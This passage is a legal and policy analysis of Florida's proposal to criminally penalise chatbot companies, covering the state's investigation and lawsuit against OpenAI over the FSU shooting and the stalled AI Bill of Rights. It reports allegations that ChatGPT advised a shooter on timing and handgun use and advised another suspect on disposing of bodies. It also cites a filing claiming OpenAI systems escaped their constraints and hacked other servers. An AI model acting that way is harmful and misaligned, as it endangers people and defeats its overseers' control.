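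The change of governor also means that DeSantis, the state's best-known supporter of AI regulation, will be out of office in March. He spent weeks in the spring publicly pressing legislators to act. His absence may matter less now that the speaker needs no persuading. But a governor can help a bill in ways a speaker can't, such as by threatening to veto legislators' projects, and nobody yet knows whether Donalds would make any effort to pass this bill.

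Uthmeier will probably remain attorney general. DeSantis appointed him in 2025, and he was seeking a full term in 2026. Focal News reported that Republicans narrowly held the Cabinet, which consists of three statewide elected officials, including the attorney general. It did not name the winners, but Uthmeier would stay in office if he was the party's candidate. Florida voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor, so Donalds could not simply replace him.

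If Uthmeier stays in office, he might be able to prosecute chatbot companies under the new law as well as publicize the proposal. Local state attorneys prosecute most crimes in Florida, but the attorney general's office includes a statewide prosecutor, who can bring cases that span more than one judicial circuit if the Legislature has listed the type of offence. If Uthmeier wants his office to bring these cases, the bill should add the new offence to that list. Otherwise the decision to charge a company might rest with 20 elected state attorneys, who could reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

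### Who has taken a position on the proposal

The clearest support came from Mark Glass, the police official who spoke alongside Uthmeier on 8 September. He called AI-generated child sexual abuse material "dangerous and deeply damaging, even when fabricated", and said it can delay investigations and create new ways to exploit children. According to *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes*, he thought legislation might be needed to combat it.

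Glass's request is narrower than Uthmeier's because it concerns AI-generated abuse material. The state doesn't have to argue about whether a chatbot "participated" in somebody else's crime, since the image the system produces is itself the problem. A separate bill on this material would probably attract less opposition than one covering every crime a chatbot might assist. Glass's remarks are evidence that the police want new tools against such material, but weaker evidence that he supports any particular rule for convicting companies.

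The News Service of Florida's story and FOX 35 Orlando's report quote only Uthmeier and Glass. Neither includes a response from DeSantis, an AI company, a trade group, a civil liberties group, a child safety group or a victim's family. Some may have responded elsewhere. Both stories covered a press conference, and without bill text, company lawyers and civil liberties groups had little to analyse.

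We can't infer these people's views on this plan from what they said about earlier bills, because the proposals are too different. Somebody could support the specific duties in the AI Bill of Rights and still think it wrong to convict a company because a burglar fooled its chatbot. DeSantis campaigned for that bill and appointed Uthmeier, but neither fact shows whether he supports this plan.

The same caution applies to the families. Megan Garcia, who sued Character Technologies over her son's suicide, later told US senators that the company's chatbots had manipulated him. Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026) recounts her testimony, but it covers the earlier legislation and was published more than six months before Uthmeier's announcement. She has an obvious interest in holding chatbot companies responsible, but that doesn't establish whether she wants prosecutors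 to do it, or under what standard.

FOX 35 Orlando raised its own objection, that the plan leaves unanswered how companies would tell lawful from unlawful use while protecting users' privacy and free speech. This problem is serious, and it gets worse as the required mental state gets weaker. Under strict liability, the Ocala company's best defence is to prevent every burglary it can, which means scanning all its users' conversations and perhaps having employees read the suspicious ones. Most of the chats they read would come from novelists, students and worried shopkeepers. If the bill instead required knowledge of the particular crime, the company would have the opposite incentive and might prefer to read nothing.

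A bill could reduce both problems by requiring reasonable safety testing and stating that companies do not have to monitor private conversations. Such a bill would probably disappoint Uthmeier, given his complaint about the Florida State University case. A sponsor will have to choose whether to take this approach, and that choice will likely determine which groups oppose the bill.

FOX 35 Orlando also said the plan could become one of the most aggressive state efforts to regulate general-purpose AI and would probably face close legal scrutiny. This seems right if the bill resembles the announcement. But committees often remove the most aggressive parts of a bill first, and suspension of business in Florida would be easy to cut because accounts of the announcement differ on it.

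### The plan on medical advice

The Florida Board of Medicine can write rules while the Legislature is out of session, as long as it gives public notice and lets people comment. The plan to act against chatbots that give medical advice therefore does not depend entirely on the March session.

The board can only make rules under powers the Legislature has already given it, and those powers mainly concern doctors. It can discipline a doctor who relies carelessly on a chatbot, but it has less power over companies that have never held a medical licence. In Florida, the Department of Health usually pursues unlicensed practice. Uthmeier may therefore get useful expertise from the board but little help in penalising chatbot companies.

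Uthmeier may be able to do more under existing criminal law. Practising a health profession without a licence is already a felony in Florida, and the state's definition of practising medicine includes diagnosing a disease or recommending treatment for it. A prosecutor could try to apply that to a company whose chatbot tells a user that a rash is shingles and which drug to take. The company would answer that it supplies information, as a medical encyclopaedia does, and that no person at the company diagnosed anybody. A court might well agree, since legislators wrote the law with human impostors in mind. Uthmeier would then need the Legislature for this part of his plan too, and the sponsor would have to decide whether to cover medical advice in the same bill as help with burglary.

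## The criminal investigation and lawsuit against OpenAI

Uthmeier's claim that Florida law has a gap came from a case his own prosecutors were already pursuing under existing law. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and attempted murder, and he was still awaiting trial a year later, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

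Reports differ on how many people the gunman wounded. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general announces criminal investigation into OpenAI over FSU shooter* (2026) both give five. Six is better supported, because it appears in the state's civil complaint and in the charges as Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) describes them. The lower count may leave out someone who was hurt while running away.

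### How the investigation became criminal

On 9 April 2026 Uthmeier posted on X that he was investigating OpenAI over activities that had "hurt kids, endangered Americans, and facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting", as Fabbro (2026) reported in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. At first his office would not say whether the inquiry was civil or criminal. On 21 April he announced in Tampa that the Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened a criminal investigation after an initial review of Ikner's chat logs. He said his office had already spent months looking at other harms linked to ChatGPT, including suicides and child sexual abuse material, according to FOX 13's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.

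Later that month the office extended the investigation to the killing of two University of South Florida doctoral students, Nahida Bristy and Zamil Limon. Perry reports that it did so after learning that the main suspect had used ChatGPT.

The extension may also help with jurisdiction, because the statewide prosecutor needs a case that spans more than one judicial circuit. The Tallahassee shooting happened in one circuit, and the South Florida case adds a second. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that two unrelated sets of killings belong together because both suspects used the same chatbot.

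### What the chat logs reportedly show

Uthmeier said Ikner had asked ChatGPT what type of gun to use, which ammunition went with it, and when to go to campus to encounter more people. Perry adds that Ikner asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to get media attention.

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) in the state's civil case also describes some of ChatGPT's answers to Ikner. ChatGPT allegedly told him that a shooting with fewer victims could still get national coverage if it happened at a major college. It also allegedly told him when the student union was busy and, minutes before the attack, how to operate the handgun. Less than a day before the attack, he had allegedly asked what would happen if there were a mass shooting at the university. He had also discussed Hitler, political violence and the Oklahoma City bombing with ChatGPT.

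This is disturbing if accurate, but the complaint takes these quotations from the lawsuit by Vandana Joshi, Chabba's widow, so they are one plaintiff's allegations repeated by another. They are also excerpts, and an answer about how a handgun works looks much worse if it came two messages after a question about victims than if it came three weeks later.

One of the excerpts in the complaint quotes ChatGPT as saying that the student union was "notably active" on Friday evenings, but the attack was on Thursday, 17 April 2025. The full logs may contain a closer match, since Uthmeier described advice about timing more generally.

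In the South Florida case, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT advised the accused, Hisham Abugharbieh, on disposing of bodies and changing a car's identification number, and on whether anyone checked cars at the crime scene.

### What the subpoenas demanded and how OpenAI responded

According to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), prosecutors used the April subpoenas to request all policies and internal training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, on cooperating with the police, and on reporting crimes. They also requested a list of everyone working on ChatGPT, OpenAI's public statements about the shooting, and organisation charts for three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting.

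The charts would help prosecutors work out whose knowledge they could attribute to the company. The policies would show what staff were supposed to do about a user like Ikner. But the published list does not include what a prosecutor would most need to prove a guilty state of mind: safety test results, internal messages about known failures, and records of whether anyone at OpenAI saw Ikner's conversations before the attack.

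Uthmeier seemed to recognise this by September, when he raised his questions about executives and said he expected to issue more subpoenas "within the next week or so", Fox 13 News reported. It is unclear whether he did, and no charges against OpenAI appear to have been filed by early December 2026.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman Kate Waters called the shooting a tragedy and said the company had proactively shared information with law enforcement, according to Fortune (2026). Presumably it did so afterward, since Uthmeier complains that nobody alerted the police before the shooting. In a separate April statement on community safety, the company said it would balance safety against "privacy and other civil liberties".

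### The civil suit

On 1 June 2026, with the criminal investigation still open, Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state circuit court in Highlands County. It was the first such suit by a state, according to *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting* (Rohrer, 2026).

Four of the ten counts rely on Florida's ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices. The others allege negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Tim Kaye, a law professor at Stetson University, had suggested a public nuisance claim in April. He said in FOX 13's *Florida attorney general investigates OpenAI, claims ChatGPT assisted FSU mass shooter* that a state without AI laws could fall back on public nuisance, as it had before. He was talking about civil law, not about whether a prosecution could succeed.

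The complaint repeatedly accuses ChatGPT of having "aided and abetted" killings, but none of the ten counts requires the state to prove that. The central claim is easier to prove. According to *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit* (Waagmeester, 2026), the state argues that OpenAI should have known the damage its chatbot would cause.

Two of the complaint's allegations about what OpenAI knew would also matter in a criminal case. The complaint alleges that OpenAI wrote in a 2023 technical report that its model might respond to unsafe input by "giving advice on committing crimes". It also alleges that the company cut months of safety testing for a later model, GPT-4o, to a week so it could launch before a Google release, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If true, the second allegation is the complaint's best evidence of recklessness,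 but Ikner is not among the five people the complaint names as GPT-4o users. Prosecutors would have to show which model he used before they could connect the rushed testing to the shooting.

Much of the complaint, including most of what it alleges about Altman's character, comes from press reports and other people's lawsuits. That is normal at this stage, but a criminal trial would need witnesses and documents.

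The suit has moved slowly. OpenAI took it to federal court, where it was assigned to Judge Aileen Cannon in Fort Pierce, and the state asked to have it returned to state court, as Breckenridge (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*. The state won in September, though the ruling decided only where the case would be heard. The federal court found that it lacked jurisdiction over the state's consumer protection claims, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

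On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for an emergency order. It would stop OpenAI and Altman from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without "third-party guardrails", according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Sutton's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, besides the shooting, he cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had escaped their constraints and hacked into other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) noted the filing's "dire terms". In early December it was unclear whether the court had ruled.

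With this request, Uthmeier is seeking something close to a monitorship and a partial suspension without a conviction or a new law. If the court grants it, legislators may reasonably ask why he needs a criminal statute to get the same thing.

Uthmeier may also be able to recover more money under the civil law, which allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation counts as wilful even if the company only should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida. If a court counted 10,000 violations, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

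Victims of the shooting are also suing OpenAI. In late September the company asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By mid-October a Pennsylvania woman injured in the attack had filed another suit, DeBois (2026) reported in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*.

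### Did OpenAI aid and abet the shooting?

In April, Uthmeier's office summarised the law on aiding and abetting without mentioning the helper's intent, which is where his theory runs into trouble.

The easiest element to prove is that **someone committed the crime**. Two people are dead, and a jury could find that somebody murdered them even if Ikner's trial had not finished. Prosecutors would also have to prove that Ikner was the person using the account, which Ars Technica describes only as "linked to" him, but that is probably not hard. The proposal would not change this, since the state would still have to prove the underlying crime.

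Florida's standard jury instruction on helping with a crime requires words or acts that the defendant intended to assist the crime and that did assist it. The explanation of the handgun best fits this requirement, because it allegedly came minutes before the shooting and concerned the weapon the gunman used. The answer about Friday evenings fits less well. Telling someone how Florida punishes school shooters seems more likely to deter him than to help him.

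OpenAI could reasonably argue that its answers made little difference, because a manual or a search engine would have told him the same things. That wouldn't be a complete defence, since a person who helps with a crime can be guilty even if the offender could have managed without the help.

In the South Florida case, the relevant offence depends on timing. Advice on disposing of a body could encourage a murder if it came beforehand. If it came only afterwards, the offence would be acting as an accessory after the fact, which has its own requirements and a lighter penalty. According to the complaint, the accused man "plotted" the deaths with ChatGPT, which implies that at least some of the advice came before the deaths.

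A bill could make this element easier or harder to prove, depending on what "participate" means in it.

Prosecutors would have to prove that **the help came from the company**. The Florida cases on corporate crime don't settle this element, because OpenAI's employees did not write ChatGPT's answers. Prosecutors would have to treat those answers as the company's own words or point to something employees did, such as designing and releasing ChatGPT.

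The second route has a nonbinding precedent against it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a civil claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack in Istanbul by hosting and recommending Islamic State content. The companies had offered the same service to everybody and had no particular connection to the attack. OpenAI would say the same about ChatGPT. Florida could reply that Twitter only passed along what other people wrote, while ChatGPT composed its own answers to one man's questions. That difference might persuade a judge that ChatGPT's help was more direct, but it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about the help.

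The proposal would help prosecutors most here, because they would not need to find an employee who took part. OpenAI would also clearly meet the test of practical control, since it designed, trained and ran ChatGPT itself.

A prosecution under existing law would have to prove that OpenAI intended the crime. It would probably fail, because nothing in the public allegations suggests that anyone at the company wanted a shooting at Florida State University.

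The 2023 technical report shows that OpenAI knew its models might sometimes advise criminals, but not that anyone at the company knew about Ikner. Some federal courts have let prosecutors combine what different employees knew, as an appeals court did in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), but combining general knowledge does not amount to an intention to kill.

If investigators found that an employee had read the conversations on 16 April and done nothing, it would badly hurt OpenAI in front of a civil jury. It still might not be enough for aiding and abetting, because knowing about a crime and failing to stop it is different from wanting it to succeed. A prosecutor would have a better case if the employee had kept the account open after realising what Ikner planned, but would still have to argue that indifference amounted to intent.

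The same problem undermines Uthmeier's claim that ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were a person. A person who gave those answers might well be arrested, but a jury could convict him only if it decided that he wanted the shooting to happen. A stranger who foolishly answered each question without thinking about the previous one would have a defence.

This obstacle would remain if a bill kept the ordinary meaning of "aid or abet," but a bill that required only recklessness would remove it and make the test results and the alleged rush to release directly relevant.

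The court can punish the company, but Florida can't convict a company of first-degree murder. The remaining possible charges are second-degree murder, manslaughter and the attempted murder of the people who survived. The state's Supreme Court expressed doubts in *Losey* about charging companies with violent offences, and those doubts could affect all of these charges.

Even a conviction might cost OpenAI very little. Fines for six counts of attempted murder, at the highest general cap of $15,000 each, would total $90,000, and the complaint values the company at more than $850 billion. Restitution and the rule that lets a court set a fine at double the gain or loss could raise the total, but the proposal's larger fines, monitorship and suspension would have a much larger effect.

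### A manslaughter charge instead

Prosecutors could avoid the problem of intent by charging OpenAI with manslaughter instead of with aiding someone else's crime. Florida's manslaughter statute covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which requires a reckless disregard for human life but not an intention to kill. The civil complaint already contains most of the argument for this charge, because its gross negligence count alleges a "conscious disregard" for the safety of people in Florida.

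This looks like a better fit for the facts than aiding and abetting. But the state would have to prove that OpenAI's recklessness caused the deaths, even though someone else deliberately fired the gun. Courts are often reluctant to blame one party for another's deliberate crime unless that crime was foreseeable. The state would argue that this one was, citing the technical report. OpenAI would answer that even if it could foresee some crimes among hundreds of millions of users, it could not foresee this one.

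Manslaughter charges also apply only to deaths. Prosecutors could not use them against the company whose chatbot helped the burglar in Ocala, so such charges would not replace Uthmeier's proposal even if they succeeded.

### What a verdict would mean for the proposal

Uthmeier's push for a new law could weaken his case against OpenAI. To charge the company, his prosecutors would have to argue in court that existing law covers what it did, but to get his bill passed, he has to persuade legislators that existing law is inadequate. OpenAI's lawyers could cite that argument in the company's defense. Uthmeier could respond that current law reaches only the worst cases, but he would then need to explain why this is one of them.

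A conviction would weaken the case for a new statute, but how much would depend on the grounds. If a jury convicted OpenAI because an employee had known about Ikner's plan and helped anyway, existing law would still not reach companies whose staff never look at the chats, and Uthmeier could fairly say that the gap remained. If the courts accepted that a chatbot's answers are the company's own acts and that general knowledge of the risk is enough for a conviction, a new statute would add much less, though Uthmeier could still argue for heavier penalties.

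The effect of a failed prosecution on Uthmeier's proposal would depend on why it failed. If a judge dismissed the charges because the law requires intent and no person at OpenAI had it, he could cite the ruling in committee as strong evidence that Florida needs a new law. If jurors decided that the chatbot's answers had made no difference to the attack, the verdict would suggest that his main example was weaker than he had claimed. If OpenAI won on constitutional grounds, a new Florida statute might fail for the same reason.

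Legislators will probably have to decide without a verdict, because a corporate prosecution this novel would almost certainly outlast the 2027 session even if Uthmeier had filed charges in December. If he files none, his supporters can say existing law prevented him from bringing charges, and his opponents can say he never had the evidence. He could help legislators judge which explanation is right by identifying the element of the crime his prosecutors could not prove.

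## The AI Bill of Rights that passed the Senate and stopped in the House

In their case against OpenAI, Uthmeier's prosecutors have to work with laws written before chatbots existed. Earlier in 2026 the Legislature considered the AI Bill of Rights, a new law for AI companies. The Senate passed it twice, with three votes against in total, and the House never voted on it. The bill is the closest precedent for Uthmeier's proposal, although it relied on civil penalties and had little to do with crime.

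### What the bill required

The bill takes its name from a list of twelve rights, which would have changed very little. Under the text published by the Florida Senate in February, courts could not treat the list as creating new rights. One of the twelve is the right to legal protection from crimes such as fraud and stalking "regardless of whether artificial intelligence is used", which sounds close to Uthmeier's concern. The duties the bill would have imposed on companies come later in the text.

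The strictest duties applied to companion chatbots. The bill defined these as systems that give human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a personal dialogue. Customer service bots, voice-activated speakers and most video game characters were exempt. ChatGPT is a borderline case. It can remember a user and hold a long personal conversation, but OpenAI could argue that it mostly answers what people ask.

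Under the bill, a company would have had to refuse a 15-year-old a companion chatbot account until a parent agreed. The parent could then have asked for copies of every conversation, limited the hours and days of use, and blocked contact with other account holders. The company would also have had to notify the parent if the child told the chatbot that she wanted to harm herself or someone else, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual material harmful to minors. If the parent asked the company to close the account, it would have had ten business days to do so, and would then have had to delete the child's personal information unless another law required keeping it.

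The notice rule covered far more software. Anyone offering a "bot" to people in Florida would have had to tell users that they were not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least once an hour after that. Only bots that employees use inside a business were exempt. Minors using companion chatbots would also have received an hourly reminder to take a break. The notice rule would have applied to the chatbot that advised the man planning the jewellery burglary in Ocala, but it would not have barred the advice.

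Under the third main duty, an AI company could not sell or disclose users' personal information unless it had removed whatever could reasonably identify them. The final text, published by the Florida Senate, made an exception for anything federal law specifically authorises.

Uthmeier complains that nobody warned the police about the university gunman, but this rule could have made such warnings harder. Because it banned disclosure as well as sale, a company that wanted to report a dangerous user would have had to find a federal law authorising the report. One may well exist for emergencies, but a company lawyer would want to check before the company contacted the police. If legislators revive the data rule alongside a criminal bill, they should add a clear exception for warnings to the police.

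The bill also included limits on government contracts with AI companies tied to countries such as China, rules for AI in schools, and a ban on using someone's AI-generated likeness in advertising without consent.

### Civil penalties and 45 days to fix a violation

The Department of Legal Affairs, which the attorney general runs, would have used the state's law on unfair and deceptive trade practices to enforce the bill's three main duties. It could have sought up to $50,000 per violation, plus legal costs. That is five times the $10,000 maximum Uthmeier can seek for most wilful violations in his civil suit against OpenAI, and more than three times Florida's general cap on fines for a life felony. A company could have paid more under this civil bill than under a new criminal law that kept the ordinary fines.

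Under the rules on minors and companion chatbots, the department would have had to show that a company acted knowingly or recklessly. The notice and data rules had no such requirement, so a company could have owed a penalty for an honest mistake.

After notifying a company of a violation in writing, the department could choose to give it 45 days to fix the violation. If the company did so to the department's satisfaction, the department could not sue over that violation. The department could not offer this period to a companion chatbot company that had knowingly disregarded a user's age.

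A company can use a period like this to add a missing pop-up, but it can't undo its part in a crime, such as a burglary, that has already happened.

With civil enforcement, the state also would not have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and it could act before anyone got hurt, since a missing notice was itself a violation. The bill also allowed a minor to recover up to $10,000 from a company that knowingly or recklessly broke the rules on companion chatbots, plus punitive damages for a consistent pattern of such conduct. But it did not let courts order the monitorship or suspension that Uthmeier wants, and violating it would not have given a company a criminal record.

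One clause could have complicated a later prosecution. It would have let the department ask a court to compel testimony from someone who refused to testify for fear of self-incrimination. If that person had a valid privilege and complied with the order, prosecutors could not have used the testimony, or evidence derived from it, against them. Executives have this privilege in Florida, though companies do not, so investigators who wanted to charge an executive would have had to weigh the risk of losing evidence before using the bill's civil powers to question him.

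### How the bill changed in the Senate

Senator Tom Leek, a Republican from Ormond Beach, filed the bill on 22 December 2025. The Commerce and Tourism Committee, which he chaired, approved it 10–0 on 21 January 2026. According to CBS News' *Florida Senate backs "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" amid tech group's opposition*, Democratic senator Carlos Guillermo Smith supported parts of it but wanted clearer definitions of AI and chatbots. Leek expected some parts to be "tightened".

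The Appropriations Committee approved a rewritten version of the bill 18–0 on 18 February, expanding it from 23 pages to 32. According to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), the committee added the 45-day period, the exemption for internal business bots, and the section on schools. It also exempted chatbots that only discuss a theme park, and replaced the definition of a companion chatbot. The definition in the Florida Senate's *SB 482* (2026), as Leek filed it, covered systems with human-like features that could sustain a relationship. The new definition describes in more detail what such a chatbot does.

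These changes mostly helped companies, and the committee made them before any House member could vote. A criminal bill would probably be changed in similar ways, and more extensively, because a vague definition is a bigger problem when the penalty is a conviction.

The Florida Senate's *CS/SB 482* (2026) shows that the full Senate amended the bill twice on 4 March and passed it 35–2 that evening. One amendment added the federal exception to the data rule. The other apparently concerned schools, since the summary in the Florida Senate's *Senate Passes Strong Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a restriction on AI teaching tools before sixth grade that the February analysis does not mention. Erin Grall, a Republican from Fort Pierce, had proposed her own changes to the same part of the bill, but the Senate adopted Leek's instead. Costeines's *Florida Senate Passes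 AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Unlikely* (2026) reported that Grall and Don Gaetz, a Republican from Pensacola, cast the only votes against the bill.

### The House lets it die in March

The House received the bill on 5 March, with eight days of the session left. It died on 13 March without reaching a House committee.

On the day of the Senate vote, Russon (2026) reported in *Senate passes AI Bill of Rights as lawmakers debate parental opt-out* that the bill was unlikely to advance because House Speaker Daniel Perez wanted the federal government to lead. Republican representative Alex Rizo of Hialeah had filed an identical companion bill, House Bill 1395, but it died in the Information Technology Budget & Policy Subcommittee.

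The bill had the governor's backing, a House sponsor, unanimous votes in two Senate committees and nearly every senator's vote, but it stopped in the House because it lacked the speaker's support.

### DeSantis tries again in April

DeSantis had already called an April special session on Florida's congressional districts. In a proclamation on 15 April, DeSantis (2026) moved it to 28 April and added two subjects, AI and "medical freedom", which mainly meant wider exemptions from childhood vaccines. He wrote that AI platforms had harmed people and society, and that the state had to protect residents, especially minors, from large technology companies.

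The wording allowed any legislation "protecting Floridians from the dangers of artificial intelligence", including an AI Bill of Rights, so a bill on criminal penalties for chatbot companies would probably have qualified. Senate leaders chose to bring back the bill they had already passed. On the same day, Albritton told senators in *Special Session Update and Planning* (2026) that Jason Brodeur, a Republican from Lake Mary, would file a bill identical to Leek's.

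The proclamation didn't mention the Florida State University shooting, but DeSantis raised it a week later, on 22 April, the day after Uthmeier announced his criminal investigation. "We see ChatGPT, what they did with this FSU shooting," he said in Jacksonville, according to Florida Phoenix's *DeSantis pressures House to pass AI Bill of Rights, references FSU shooting* (2026). He also mentioned teenagers harmed by chatbots and predicted that voters would ask House members, "Why are you siding with big tech against the people of this state?"

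The teenagers were a much better argument for this bill than the shooting was. The accused gunman was 20, so the rules on parental consent and alerts would not have covered him even if ChatGPT counted as a companion chatbot. He would have been notified that he was talking to a machine, but he presumably knew that already. The bill did not require a company to call the police about an adult who asked when a student union was busy, or make it liable for answering. If DeSantis wanted a law that responded to the shooting, Uthmeier's September proposal comes much closer.

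An hour before the session opened, DeSantis released a 30-second video that accused AI of grooming children and chatbots of coaching them to suicide. "These billionaires are the new digital Epsteins," it said, a reference to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Within minutes of opening the House, Perez told members they would deal only with the congressional map. The Miami Herald's *GOP-led Florida House plays hardball with DeSantis on AI, medical freedom* describes both events.

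The Senate passed the bill anyway, 37–1, with only Grall voting against it (Costeines, *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead*, 2026). The House sent it to the same subcommittee where Rizo's bill had died in March, and it died there the next day (Florida Senate, *SB 2-D*, 2026). The Daily Signal reported that Brodeur called the bill "probably dead" for the time being but expected the Legislature to return to AI every year.

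### Perez's two reasons

Perez's first reason was that no House member had filed a bill on AI before the special session began, which was true. DeSantis also complained that not one House Republican "could even be bothered to file a bill".

But the lack of a House bill doesn't explain much. The House ignored the bill Rizo filed for the regular session, and it didn't need its own bill in April because it could have voted on the one the Senate sent over. Members had less than two weeks to file after DeSantis added AI to the agenda, and they already knew what their speaker thought. The lack of a bill looks more like a result of Perez's opposition than a reason for it. Still, if Uthmeier's proposal had a House sponsor, a reluctant committee chair couldn't use this excuse.

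Perez's second reason was that the federal government should lead. He cited President Trump's executive order on state AI laws and said, "This is bigger than just one state." The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Profile in Courage* (2026) also quotes him calling AI policy a national security concern.

He had held this position throughout the regular session. Leek had answered it in January: "If we don't act, and Congress doesn't act, those protections won't exist" for children and vulnerable adults. He also argued that his protections were in line with what Trump wanted. Carson Good, whom DeSantis had appointed to the board that oversees the state's universities, told The Daily Signal that he couldn't understand why Florida Republicans trusted the federal government so much on this subject. Martinez points out in *Mind the Gap*, a University of Miami law review article, that an executive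 order can't repeal a state law by itself. The order therefore did not prevent the House from voting.

Perez's argument is also stronger for some kinds of AI law than for others. It makes sense to have one national rule for testing a model that might help someone build a weapon, since the weapon could be used anywhere. It's harder to see the national security interest in whether a Florida teenager needs a parent's permission to talk to a chatbot. Uthmeier could make much the same argument for his own proposal, because crimes such as burglary are local and states have always written most of their own criminal law.

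There may have been other reasons. The Daily Signal reported that the White House had contacted Perez and his staff about opposing the bill. It also reported that Leading the Future, a political fundraising group linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, endorsed Perez the week before the special session. However, the endorsement came more than a month after the House had let the bill die in March, and a source close to House leaders said Perez had opposed it on principle before the White House contacted him.

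He and DeSantis also disliked each other's way of governing. For most of the previous six years the House had given the governor nearly everything he asked for, according to Route Fifty's *Florida Speaker kills DeSantis’ AI regulation, vaccine repeal bills* (2026), and Perez was determined to end that. The vaccine bill died the same morning, although Perez objected to it for unrelated reasons. It is hard to know how an AI bill would have done if someone other than DeSantis had asked for it. The 2027 session may provide an answer, since DeSantis is leaving and Garrison is urging the House to act.

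### Did the bill cover too much?

The main opponent in the Senate was the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that represents Apple, Google and Meta, according to Axios' *Inside Florida's push to regulate AI*. In a letter to senators on 9 January, CCIA (2026) argued that the bill's definitions were so vague that they would cover customer service chats, office software and tools for disabled people, and treat them all alike.

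This was partly wrong even about the original bill, which exempted customer service bots from the rules on companion chatbots. It was right about the notices, since a shop's automated returns assistant would still have had to tell customers that it was not human. That seems a fairly small burden, and some customers would welcome the notice.

The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an advocacy group that campaigns against taxes and regulation, repeated critics' complaint that the bill could cover even weather apps. It blamed the definition of AI, which included any machine-based system that makes predictions for goals that humans set. A weather app does make predictions, and the data rule applied to any business that "implements" AI. The app would not have needed parental consent to provide forecasts, but its owner could not have sold users' identifiable personal data. Many supporters would probably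 welcome that, but the definition was too broad if the Senate meant to regulate only chatbot companies.

A criminal bill could easily repeat this mistake. If it used the same definition of AI and made distributors liable, it could cover navigation software that helped a burglar avoid traffic. Uthmeier's proposal is about chatbots, so a sponsor would be wise to define chatbots rather than borrow the Senate's definition of AI.

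CCIA also objected to the words "knowing or reckless", which it called undefined and highly subjective. This objection is less persuasive, because courts have long experience with both terms, and removing them would have left companies liable without fault, as they already were under the notice and data rules. In its letter, the group asked for an "actual-knowledge standard" in the section on AI-generated likenesses, to protect companies that don't know how customers use their tools. The same standard in a criminal law would protect nearly every chatbot company.

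The letter had also asked for a chance to fix honest mistakes before penalties applied, and in February the Senate added a 45-day period for doing so. In a statement on 27 April, the day before the special session, CCIA still made most of the same objections and did not mention the 45-day period. Concessions may not end industry opposition to a criminal bill either, though they may still be worth making to persuade undecided legislators.

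### Parental consent and identity checks

The supporters' strongest argument for the bill was that it would protect children. Leek said senators had heard "devastating testimony" from parents, and that chatbots could make children or vulnerable adults believe they were talking to a human. At the January hearing, Ryan Kennedy of the Florida Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, said a third of children were choosing AI companions for "serious interactions" and that some relationships with chatbots had ended in death. The Florida AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions, and the Christian Family Coalition, a conservative advocacy group, also supported the bill, though they agree on little else.

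Leek's argument supports parental controls better than hourly notices. A parent who receives an alert about self-harm can intervene. A lonely teenager can become attached to a chatbot even though she knows it is software, and she has probably stopped reading the notices by the fifth one of the evening.

Opponents answered that everyone would lose some privacy under a parental consent requirement, because a company has to collect information about all its users to identify the minors. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance predicted a "show-your-papers system" that would require people to submit official identification or biometric data. CCIA predicted that many companies would ban minors, including those who use AI for schoolwork, and argued that this would restrict teenagers' constitutional right to information.

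The bill did not require identity documents. Because a violation had to be knowing or reckless, a company that made an honest and reasonable effort to identify minors would have had a good defence. But the more a company feared a $50,000 penalty, the more checking it would have done, and banning minors would have cost even less. Opponents exaggerated when they treated ID checks as nearly certain, but they were right that the bill gave companies an incentive to check more.

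The bill's legal position was also uncertain. The Senate's staff noted that in June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages, and that a federal appeals court had let Florida enforce its limits on children's social media accounts while a challenge continued. CCIA is one of the challengers. The Texas case offers the bill limited support, because states have more power to restrict children's access to pornography than to ordinary conversation. The social media case is more similar, but the appeals court had not yet decided whether Florida's law was constitutional.

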